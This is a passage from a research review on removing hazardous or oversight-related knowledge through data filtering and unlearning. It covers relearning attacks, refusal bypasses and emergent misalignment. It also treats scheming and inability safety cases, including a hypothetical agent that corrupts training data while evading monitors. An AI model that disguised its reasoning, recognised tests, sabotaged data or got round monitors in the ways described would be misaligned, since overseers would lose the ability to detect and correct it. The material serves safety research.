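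This may also help explain why the choice of retraining text matters so little. Many kinds of text share the same dominant components, so retraining on unrelated text could push the model back along them. The derivation assumes that the retraining text and the forgotten text share these components, which may not be true of every kind of harmless text.

This agrees with Dang and colleagues' description of RMU as a method that floods the model's internal signal with random noise, making the knowledge harder for the model to reach. Such noise can be removed without reteaching the model the facts.

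### Partly hardened methods

Xiao and colleagues used their analysis to develop Minor Component Unlearning, which removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Unlearning then acts mainly on the directions that are slow to recover. They combined it with an earlier technique that removes heavily used directions from each weight update, which the table calls update projection. They tested both on two basic methods, RMU and MLP Breaking, and then retrained the models using the method Deeb and Roger had proposed. The scores below are for cybersecurity questions left out of the retraining. The original model scored 57.6%, and the last column shows how much of the original model's above-chance accuracy each model had after retraining.

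| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of original above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| RMU, update projection | 28.0% | 50.5% | 78% |
| RMU, both techniques | 31.7% | 43.3% | 56% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking, update projection | 20.2% | 37.2% | 37% |
| MLP Breaking, both techniques | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

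The best combination cuts the recovered share from 94% to 20% and lowers the MMLU score by less than half a point. This is a large improvement over the methods of 2024. But Minor Component Unlearning does little by itself. Adding it to plain RMU lowered the score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

Biology knowledge looks harder to keep out. Retraining raised the RMU-treated model's score on the biology questions from 26.7% to 49.8%, and update projection reduced the final score only to 47.6%. The original model scored 64.0%, so both treated models regained around 60% of its accuracy above chance.

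The 20% figure comes from only one limited amount of retraining. Xiao and colleagues argue that retraining can't reliably rebuild the minor components however long it continues, because the adjustments along those directions average out. But someone with enough hazardous text could still teach the model the subject from scratch.

Other approaches have had mixed results. TAR simulates an attacker's fine-tuning while it trains the model to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and general ability in earlier tests. Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one. The new model learns from the unlearned model's behavior without copying its weights, so it shouldn't inherit the knowledge hidden in them. Rathi and Radford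 report that the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. The method has only been shown on models of up to 500 million weights, with up to 500 steps of retraining, and it gives up the main advantage of unlearning, which is not having to train a new model.

### Filtered models under further training

A model trained on filtered data never learned the removed knowledge, so retraining has to teach it rather than uncover it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on scientific text about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any of the ten earlier studies they compared. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, while the unlearning-style safeguards tested for comparison failed more than ten times sooner.

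The filtered models did best against every kind of interference with their weights or activations except an attack that disturbs the activations directly so that the model answers more questions correctly. This attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but it did not work when the model had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the options together. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance brought out general tricks for multiple-choice exams rather than knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack, and possibly slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

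The 305 million tokens used for fine-tuning were about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. The strict filter removed 8.42% of the documents in a main corpus of 500 billion tokens. If those documents were of average length, they contained roughly 42 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning data was less than 1% of that amount. The second comparison is rough because many of the removed documents were harmless, but the experiment clearly used a small amount of fine-tuning data.

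O'Brien and colleagues doubt that it is enough. They write that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. They add that experiments like theirs only set a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, and that a different attack would probably get more out of their models.

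O'Brien and colleagues argue, more hopefully, that an attacker's main obstacle may be getting the data. WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000, from which they infer that collecting good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help, and that truly hazardous text may be even harder to assemble. The $200,000 covered exam questions as well as text, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of the text alone. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how effectively it teaches a model.

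If data is the main obstacle to restoring removed knowledge, some of the protection lies outside the model and would depend on who has collections of hazardous text, including the text a developer's own filter set aside. That protection would be weakest against a well-funded group with its own scientists, although such a group presumably needs the model's help least.

### Resistance and model size

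Rathi and Radford measured resistance to relearning in a way that allows comparison across model sizes. They fine-tuned each model on medical text, their harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and counted the tokens it needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They tuned the retraining separately for each model to minimize the number of steps. Among their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed the fewest tokens. A model needed 1.5 times as many when a filter had removed whole documents from its training data, 3 times as many when training merely didn't reward it for predicting medical tokens, and 13 times as many when a placeholder replaced those tokens.

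The RMU model started out much worse at medical text than the filtered models but caught up sooner. Its loss fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved gradually, as one would expect if the RMU model still had the medical knowledge and the filtered models were learning it.

This suggests a practical way to tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. If an unlearned model regains a subject much faster than a model that never learned it, the difference in speed reflects what the unlearning left behind. By that standard, RMU left a lot of medical knowledge behind. The model trained with placeholders, the closest in the experiment to one that never learned medicine, needed 13 times as much retraining as the RMU model.

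In Rathi and Radford's experiment, document filtering was only 1.5 times better than RMU, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had a more than tenfold advantage. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text, and compared filtering with circuit breaking on an exam. Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance the hazardous text it missed against the harmless text it removed, and counted a model as restored only when it matched the unfiltered one. A filter that misses more text leaves the model with more hazardous knowledge to build on. The resistance that filtering provides therefore seems to depend heavily on how much the filter misses, and a developer shouldn't assume that the tenfold figure applies to a different filter.

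Larger models also needed less retraining to recover the removed knowledge, as a share of the computing power used to pretrain them, and this share fell faster for RMU than for any form of filtering. If the trend continues, filtering's advantage over RMU will grow with model size, but both protections will weaken relative to the computing power used for pretraining.

Restoring removed knowledge can take more computing power in a larger model even if it takes a smaller share of the computing power used for pretraining. Suppose one model takes 100 times as much computing power to pretrain as another, and restoring its removed knowledge takes a share ten times smaller. Restoring the larger model's knowledge would still take ten times as much computing power. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size of model, so their experiment can't show whether the total rises or falls with model size.

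### Giving the model the text

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without help, and hard for someone without training but easy once they had read the abstract. The models answered the questions both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

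When given the abstracts, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered the questions well. Filtering had removed facts from the models but left their ability to read intact. Circuit breaking worked better here because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering the questions even when the abstracts contained the answers.

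Filtering, circuit breaking and the two together all failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. This isn't surprising, because further training defeats circuit breaking, and filtering doesn't affect what a model does with text it can read. The two protections make up for each other's weaknesses only if nobody can change the weights, so combining them is most useful to a developer who keeps the model closed.

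However, circuit breaking would interfere with the restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues propose for trusted users, because it stops the model from using the material it looks up. A developer who wanted both would probably need one version of the model for the public and another for trusted users.

In the open-book test, the researchers gave the model a short passage containing the answer to each question, and they meant the questions to be trivial for anyone who had read the passage. Making a weapon would be harder, because it would involve choosing among many documents, noticing when they disagree and working out why a procedure failed. A model can also repeat what it reads without understanding it. Given a question containing medical terms, Rathi and Radford's small filtered models repeated the terms but almost always used them wrongly. Larger models would probably do better,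 but passing an open-book test doesn't show that a model can do expert work from documents.

### Search tools

Many AI systems now search the web, so an attacker may not need to find the hazardous information first. O'Brien and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024) for the point that a model doesn't have to know harmful information to provide it. They also cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that models often behave less safely when given search tools.

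O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to search for, the user could find it without the model, so a model that repeats it would add little. Filtering would still protect against the case that matters most, where the model supplies something the user could not have found.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues somewhat supports this reply. Beginners with AI models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than beginners with only the internet, though the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Those models also had the knowledge in their weights, so a filtered model with a search engine would probably have helped less.

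The reply is weaker when the text is easy to find but hard to use. A beginner may not understand a research paper, but a model can translate it, explain it, compare it with others and answer questions about it. The reply also doesn't cover private documents, such as an expert's notes, which someone who obtained them might need a model to understand. And it concerns human users, whereas an AI system pursuing its own aims would do the searching itself.

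A filtered model might search badly because it wouldn't know the technical terms to search for or recognise which results were important. O'Brien and colleagues supplied the passages themselves, so their experiment doesn't measure this. A useful test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search engine and compare how often each finds the right source.

### Working out what is missing

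A capable model might also reconstruct missing facts from the science it was allowed to learn. Filters target text about a dangerous subject, but developers want to prevent a dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves an ability without containing knowledge of the subject, and that filters could miss it because its influence is hard to trace.

They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to measure what the filtered models retained. The filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models seem to have learned roughly which text is medical, but little about how medicine is organised. This is far from reconstructing medicine, although the largest of these models had only 1.8 billion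 weights.

Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a much larger model could pick up a missing skill from only a few examples in its prompt. They expect such a model to need long reasoning, which would help a monitoring system. But a downloaded copy has no monitoring system, so an attacker would need only more time and computing power for the extra reasoning.

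## Removing what a misaligned model would draw on

A model with harmful aims of its own could use weapons knowledge without any user asking for it. A developer concerned about misalignment could also remove two other kinds of text. The first is text that would help a model deceive its supervisors, such as research on how evaluators detect misbehaving AI systems. The second is text that may influence what the model tends to do, such as fiction and commentary in which AI systems turn against people.

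Removing knowledge about weapons or supervision is meant to ensure that a model would fail even if it tried to cause harm, while removing text that shapes behaviour is meant to make it less inclined to try. A model that is less inclined to cause harm might still be able to, so a developer couldn't use that result in an inability argument. The result would support a trustworthiness argument, that the system could cause a catastrophe but would not.

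Filtering out weapons knowledge works the same way against misuse and misalignment, but the ways around it differ. Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can retrain it on hazardous text, while a misaligned model running on the developer's computers can't easily retrain itself. It may still be able to find such text with a search tool, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use hazardous text that appeared in the prompt. Giving the public a filtered model and approved researchers an unfiltered one also helps less against misalignment than against misuse. Restricting access this way limits how many people can reach the knowledge, but the unfiltered model still exists and could itself be misaligned.

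### Knowledge about testing and supervision

An AI system could hide its aims more easily if it knew how its developers look for hidden aims. It might learn this in pretraining, because researchers publish their methods and discuss them online. Language models can sometimes apply a fact from their training data when the prompt doesn't mention it, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. A model that had read about a certain kind of safety test might recognise one and behave well only until it was over.

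*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, an online essay, proposes leaving two kinds of documents out of training data: those about how models work inside, which might help a model become aware of itself, and those about techniques for aligning AI systems and detecting misaligned ones. The bluntest version would drop whole discussion sites and the main archive of machine-learning papers. The essay's claim that developers could gain a lot of safety this way, with almost no loss of general ability, is a conjecture.

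In 2025, at the end of their account of Anthropic's weapons filter, Chen and colleagues made a narrower proposal to remove AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage, scheming or reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the intended task). They would also remove documents that encourage such behaviour. They thought this might make a model both less capable of misbehaving and less inclined to. A developer would have to measure the two effects separately, since only the first counts towards inability. Chen and colleagues left the idea to future work and did not test it.

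Rathi and Radford likewise distinguish between filtering that shifts a model's character, reduces dangerous propensities, or limits its ability to scheme. For the third, they cite Westover (2025) on removing content about alignment and evaluation. They expect their results to extend to all three, but their experiments covered only medicine.

In the closest thing to a direct test, Kyle O'Brien, Spencer Kitts, Cameron Tice and Alek Westover pretrained models with and without text relevant to subverting human oversight. Filtering out that text significantly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject while preserving their general knowledge of machine learning. This doesn't show that a filtered model would fail if it tried to deceive someone, so there is still little evidence that filtering makes a model unable to subvert oversight.

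Removing this knowledge would probably make a model less useful for safety research, such as designing tests or finding flaws in monitoring systems. For this work, a developer could keep a version that has the knowledge, but the model that knew the most about supervision would then be working most closely with the systems that supervise it.

A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. It could infer from ordinary writing about exams, audits and police work that people test those they don't yet trust, and that some people behave differently when watched. Rathi and Radford's worry that a large model might learn a lot from a few passages the filter missed applies here too. An AI system that writes software for its developer could also come across the monitoring code.

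New text on the subject also keeps appearing. Kyle O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will train on detailed post-mortems of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says it is unclear how much this would help a misaligned model.

### Documents about AI systems

Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about AI, and much of it describes machines that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. If a prompt identifies the model as an AI assistant, the model may act like the machines in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

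*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by comparing four models with 6.9 billion weights whose training data differed in its coverage of AI. The baseline used ordinary data and started from the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained. For the second model, a keyword filter removed any document that mentioned a leading AI company, a technical term such as "large language model" or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000. It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, including a lot of neutral writing about AI, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of frightening stories.

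The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote these documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and fiction. In each one, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action, and the document explains why.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety texts. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned one would be useful for many aims, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values while it appears to follow the specification. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions.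 Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to situations without matching documents.

They tested the models after pretraining and again after post-training, which consisted of training on about 2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

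| Pretraining data | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, with documents about aligned AI | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering lowered the misalignment rate by 14 percentage points before post-training and by 6 points after it. Adding documents about aligned AI worked much better, and its effect lasted. Filtering made little further difference once those documents were in the data. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small gain doesn't justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text.

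The baseline's 45% is close to the 50% that a model would score by choosing at random. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose the first option. Tice and colleagues averaged the results over both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the drop from 45% to 31% may therefore have occurred because the filtered model's choices depended more on the content of the options, not because it had better inclinations.

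Before post-training, the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one on a test of traits such as narcissism and manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues think that it had not learned well how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

The 9% figure may be partly due to how closely the added documents resembled the test questions. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a kind and loyal AI companion, but it did much worse. They suggest that their main documents' similarity to the questions may be the biggest reason for the difference. The rate was also low on the held-back questions, so the effect went beyond the exact situations in the documents, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those questions too, from the same kind of literature.

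The documents about misaligned AI raised the misalignment rate slightly at first, but after post-training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline did. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only in a short extra round at the end of pretraining, the rate rose to 74% and was still 43% after post-training, above the baseline's 34%. They have no clear explanation for why the timing matters so much.

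All of these figures come from fairly weak models answering multiple-choice questions about what an AI assistant would do, with one training run for each kind of data. A more capable system might act differently when given tools and a long task.

### How easily tendencies change

After post-training, Tice and colleagues also trained their models on 728 million tokens of harmless exam questions and Python programming. The misalignment rates stayed roughly the same.

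By contrast, training a model on bad advice in one field can make it misaligned in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on dangerous medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless recommendations about extreme sports, and all four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI systems. One model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

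To restore weapons knowledge that a filter kept out, someone needs text that contains it, but they can restore a tendency by training the model on text about something else. Training on poor investment advice, for example, was enough to change how a model answered questions about politics. Filtering the pretraining data to prevent a tendency therefore gives much less protection against someone who can retrain the model.

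### The puzzle of toxic text

Developers have long filtered insults, threats and other toxic text out of pretraining data, mainly to stop models from producing it. Two studies from 2025, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues (not the Li group behind WMDP), found that this can backfire. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both studies removed toxic or otherwise harmful text before training small models, then trained the models to be safe. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data.

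O'Brien and colleagues then ran their own attacks on the models from Maini and colleagues. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour could still get past their safety training.

Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. Rathi and Radford similarly report that models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text are worse at recognising it. It is hard to train a model to refuse only abusive requests if it can't tell them from ordinary ones.

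This seems to conflict with the success of filtering hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, which can be removed. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to try to comply with a harmful request. For example, it can write an insult with words it learned from harmless text. The researchers call this explanation speculation, and they ran no experiment designed to test it.

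The results on AI behaviour only partly fit the explanation. Filtering reduced misaligned choices, so it has some effect on propensity, but adding examples of good behaviour worked far better than filtering out bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that their helpful documents often describe an AI system that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model was trained on few descriptions of such choices. They also link the surprising improvement in the model trained on documents about misaligned AI to the toxicity results, since early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

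Filtering for tendencies can also fail because a model can combine individually harmless training examples with what it learned in pretraining and infer a whole character that nobody intended, as Zershaaneh Qureshi describes in a podcast summary. A filter that checks each document separately would not remove these examples.

### When the remaining text implies the missing fact

Precise knowledge isn't always easy to filter either. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, and controlled everything a model read. Some sentences went from a drug to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", and others went from an effect to a drug that causes it. The researchers counted a sentence as hazardous only if it went from a harmful effect to a drug, because a poisoner would ask which drug causes a given harm. They allowed warnings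 about a drug's side effects, which patients need.

They then trained small models, with 135 million weights, on different selections of this text. After safety training, all of the models refused direct requests for harm, so the researchers tried to get past the refusals by manipulating the start of the model's reply and by fine-tuning the model on harmless material.

| Training data | Success of reply manipulation | Success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
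|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| All mentions of harmful effects removed | near zero | near zero | 53.9% |
| Hazardous sentences removed, safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The models in the first row were never trained on a hazardous sentence, but they could infer hazardous information from the side-effect warnings. Removing the warnings as well stopped this, but lowered accuracy on safe questions by almost 20 points.

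This doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because the first filter removed one way of stating a fact but left the fact in the data, so the models did not have to discover anything new. The experiment does show that a filter has to remove all the text from which a model can easily infer the hazardous fact, and some of that text may be useful to everyone else. The inference took a single step in a tiny world. Working out how to make a real weapon would take many more, although better models can presumably manage more steps. Hiding how developers supervise AI systems would run into the same problem, because a public report of how a system was caught also reveals something about how to avoid being caught.

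The best result, in the last row, came from a method that doesn't depend on the model lacking knowledge. Li, Tang and colleagues inserted a short label after each passage of the training text, marking it as safe or unsafe, and then trained the model to label its own replies as it wrote them and to stop when one became unsafe. The model could presumably still infer the harmful answers. Its habit of checking itself is a propensity, so the low attack rates would not support a claim that it was unable to answer. The researchers assumed that attackers could reach the model only through the developer's interface, including its fine-tuning service, so the results do not show what someone with the weights could do.

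### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

If models need to know about a harmful subject in order to refuse it, filtering weapons knowledge could leave a model that responds unpredictably to questions about weapons. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as the forbidden subject. They fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion weights to refuse common health questions in one sentence and answer everyday requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the training three times with different random starting points.

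The model trained on data in which a placeholder replaced medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The model that could see the medical tokens in training but was not rewarded for predicting them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model barely distinguished health questions from everyday requests.

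Rathi and Radford think that refusal was easy for the placeholder model because it only had to separate words it had learned from words it had not. Toxic text can't be recognized this way, because the same words appear in harmless sentences and a model has to judge how someone is using them. This would explain why filtering made refusal training easier for medicine and harder for toxicity. A model that refuses because a subject is unfamiliar also can't easily refuse one part of the subject while answering questions about another, as a biology company would probably want it to.

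Writing on how to supervise AI systems seems to fall between medicine and toxic text in how well filtering would work. Parts of it have a technical vocabulary, so a filter could probably make a model as ignorant of the details of a particular monitoring method as Rathi and Radford's models were of medicine. But the idea of behaving well only while being watched appears in ordinary novels and news reports, and no filter could remove it without removing much of what a model needs to understand people.

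## Whether one inability argument covers both risks

A developer who wants one safety case to cover both misuse and misalignment has to show that every premise of the inability argument holds against both malicious users and misaligned models. Shah and colleagues set out the argument for misuse. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues set it out for scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues misaligned aims.

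### The argument about a malicious user

Shah and colleagues begin by asking who might want to cause severe harm, what they would want from the model, and how much damage would follow. A developer uses the answers to set a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to do the harm, compared with the tools they already have. Testers then give the model proxy tasks, from multiple-choice exams to trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help. If the model does badly enough, the developer concludes that it would not make misuse much easier and needs no special safeguards.

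A developer can go wrong at any of these steps. A threshold such as helping an amateur build a bioweapon is vague until someone decides which weapons count and how much help matters. Developers also can't test constantly while a model improves, so they set the pass mark early, leaving a margin of some extra computing power or a few months before the model reaches the threshold.

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Shah and colleagues mention a cybersecurity benchmark on which other researchers raised performance up to 20-fold, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. Shah's team wants testers to match the effort of a motivated attacker, but regards how much effort is enough as an open question.

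### The argument about a misaligned model

Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

The middle factor is a propensity. Balesni and colleagues think a safety case can't yet rest mainly on it, because researchers don't agree on how, or whether, anyone can show that a model won't scheme. An inability argument relies on one of the other factors being very small. If a scheming model would succeed in causing harm at most one time in a thousand, the whole risk is at most one in a thousand, even if the model is certain to scheme.

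Scheming inability is the claim that the model can't deceive its overseers well enough to get away with anything. To scheme, a model has to recognise that someone with opposing goals can interfere with its plans, then respond by playing along for a while, getting around the oversight, or trying to change what the overseers want. Balesni and colleagues also distinguish kinds of scheming reasoning by how easily a monitor could notice them. A model might write its plan in plain words, disguise it in text that looks innocent, or work it out without writing anything. A model that can scheme only by writing out its reasoning could still count as unable to scheme in a setting where it isn't allowed to write intermediate text.

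Harm inability is the claim that the model couldn't do the damage even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. The claim can cover every setting or only one. For example, an extremely persuasive model can't persuade anyone of much if all it can write is a category label for each message.

The harm inability argument closely resembles the misuse argument. Scheming inability helps little against misuse, since a malicious user doesn't need the model to deceive anyone. It can even fail to cover harm that looks like misalignment. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to insert security flaws into code when its prompt gave a certain year. A model can carry out a plan like this without being able to devise it, because a person devised it. Balesni and colleagues therefore want a developer who relies on scheming inability to also show that nobody has tampered with the training data, or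 that the model couldn't do harm even if someone had.

### The premises compared

| | Malicious user | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No user could cause the harm with the model's help | The model could not cause the harm even if it tried |
| Adversary | A person or group, with their own skills, documents and money | The model, with the tools and access its developer gives it |
| What must be missing | Knowledge that would take the user well beyond what existing tools allow | Some ability that every route to the harm requires, or the ability to deceive overseers |
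| Who could restore it | Anyone who can retrain the weights, or who can supply the missing text | The developer, through later training, or the model itself, if it can search |
| How far to trust the tests | Testers may have tried less hard than an attacker would | Testers may not have tried hard enough, and the model may have a reason to fail |
| How long the claim lasts | Until someone retrains the model or builds better software around it | Until the developer adds new abilities, tools or access |

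For weapons, a model's lack of a single body of knowledge can satisfy the third row for both adversaries. The other rows depend on how the developer releases the model and what the model can access.

### The case for a single argument

Shah and colleagues think that many inability arguments for misuse carry over directly to misalignment. For example, they say that if a model isn't good enough at hacking to cause harm when a skilled human uses it, it probably can't cause harm by hacking on its own either. A skilled person can let the model work alone, but can also correct its mistakes, choose its targets and supply what it lacks, so the two together should be at least as dangerous as the model by itself.

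This is a strong argument, but it assumes the person has at least as much access as the model. An AI agent working inside its developer's company may reach code and data that no outside user can.

The argument also needs a test of what the model can do by itself, but misuse tests often measure how much it adds to what a person can already do. A model that knows exactly as much about hacking as an expert would give the expert almost nothing new, so it could stay below a misuse threshold set for experts. Acting on its own, though, it would be an expert hacker that could run in many copies at once. This model would exceed a threshold set for beginners, but the general difficulty remains. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, tested only beginners, so its result is little evidence of what the same models could do with skilled helpers.

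If a model lacks hazardous knowledge, its developer can make a claim about the model itself, without having to show how much difference it makes to a particular user. The developer also doesn't have to judge intent, which may be the greatest attraction of removing the knowledge. Otherwise, the developer has to tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist by what they type, and predict what the model will do in untested situations. Both judgements are hard, and mistakes can go unnoticed. If the developer keeps the weights private and the model lacks the knowledge, the model is safer whether the bad intent is the user's or its own.

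The same is true when misuse and misalignment are combined. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, point out that Google DeepMind's safety framework evaluates misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research separately, which leaves out combinations of them. A misaligned model might recruit a malicious person, or a malicious person might train a model to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues attribute a catastrophe to the AI system in all of these cases, provided the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. If the plan depends on knowledge that neither the model nor the person has, the developer doesn't need to know which of them started it.

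Data filtering also produces evidence that, unlike test results, doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Balesni and colleagues note that a developer could in theory argue inability from an understanding of the system alone. As a trivial example, they say that GPT-2's design and training data are enough to show that it can't process audio. A record of what a filter removed is weaker evidence, because a filter misses some documents and a model may infer some of the missing information, whereas GPT-2 has no way of taking in sound at all. But the developer creates the record before the model exists, so no motive that the model later acquires can change it.

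An earlier model could still interfere with the filtering. Developers already use language models to label training text, and Balesni and colleagues list tampering with a successor's training data among the things a scheming model might do. A developer who relies on the filtering record would need some assurance that the model that helped produce it had not tampered with the process.

### A weapons case in which the argument holds

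Suppose a developer filters hazardous biology out of a model's pretraining data, keeps the weights secret, offers no fine-tuning service, and deploys the model as a chat assistant without a search tool. The developer wants to rule out that someone releases a dangerous pathogen they could not have made without the model.

A malicious user who asks a filtered model for instructions gets nothing useful, and jailbreaks don't help because the model lacks the knowledge. The user can't retrain the model, but they can paste scientific papers into the conversation, and the model will read them. The developer therefore adds circuit breaking, which stopped filtered models from using hazardous text in the prompt in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

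If the user is harmless but the model is misaligned, the model still lacks the same knowledge and has no search tool or way to retrain itself. It also cannot physically do the laboratory work, so it would have to persuade people to do it, and it could give them only the same useless instructions.

The developer can therefore support both claims with the record of the filtering, low scores that stay low after fine-tuning, and proof that outsiders can't access the weights. It doesn't need to show that its users or its model are honest. Strictly, only the missing knowledge is an inability. The secret weights and the lack of a search tool are restrictions, which Clymer and colleagues would count as control.

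Removal only protects against harm that depends on what the model knows. A terrorist group might have its own virologist, and a misaligned model might recruit one. In either case the model could still help with planning, money and persuasion. This limitation applies to both misuse and misalignment, so it isn't a reason to make a separate inability argument for each.

Changing how a model is released affects the inability argument differently for each risk. Publishing the weights weakens the claim about malicious users first, because they can retrain the model, while a misaligned copy would still lack the knowledge until someone did. Adding a search tool helps a misaligned model more than publishing the weights does, because the model can then look for the missing text on its own. A malicious user could already search the web, and gains mainly from having the model find and explain the results.

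The evidence for this case comes from models with about 7 billion weights, and nobody has publicly shown that filtering works as well on the most capable models. The example shows that the reasoning is sound if the filter works.

### A sabotage case in which it fails

Balesni and colleagues list three abilities through which a scheming model could do serious harm and which developers don't usually test for when they are thinking about misuse:

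- **Sabotage of AI systems.** The model plants flaws in its developer's computer systems or in other models, for example by corrupting the data used to train a safety monitor.
- **Sabotage of AI research.** The model misleads researchers about their results, for example by leaving negative findings out of a safety report.
- **Targeted persuasion.** The model persuades or coerces someone powerful, or someone with access to critical equipment, to take an extreme action.

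They work through an invented example of the first kind. An AI company uses an agent to prepare training data for other models, which the company then supplies to business partners. The agent can complete on its own a task that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. It can run code in a closed environment and read the company's code and internal messages, but it has no open internet access. In one job, it prepares examples for a model that will copy invoices into spreadsheets. A misaligned agent could alter a few of the payment details so that the model would send some of a partner's money to the wrong account.

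The developer first argues that the agent is unable to scheme. It trains the agent's model on half of its tests for scheming and examines it on the other half. The argument fails because the model passes most of the tests for scheming in plain view and shows a basic ability to disguise its reasoning, and nobody will watch the agent at all times. The developer then argues that the agent is unable to cause harm. This fails too, because the model does well on many of the tests for sabotage, and when testers simulate the job and tell the agent to corrupt the data, it succeeds about half the time. The numbers are made up, but the situation is plausible.

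Filtering weapons knowledge out of this model wouldn't stop the agent from corrupting data, because the agent does that with programming, planning and an understanding of what a good dataset looks like. The company bought or built it for those skills, and without the skills to prepare corrupted data, it couldn't prepare sound data either. Earlier attempts to remove only the dangerous parts of computer security and virology have damaged models' knowledge of both fields as a whole, and in this case there is no separate dangerous part to remove.

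Even a careful misuse assessment might have missed the problem, because an outside user has no access to the company's training data and so could not have used the model for this attack. The assumption that a skilled person with the model is always at least as dangerous as the model alone is false here, because the model has access that the person lacks.

In the example, the developer falls back on control. It tries three monitoring arrangements, and a red team defeats the first two. In the third, an automated monitor misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags. Half of the attacks that nobody notices fail because the agent makes mistakes:

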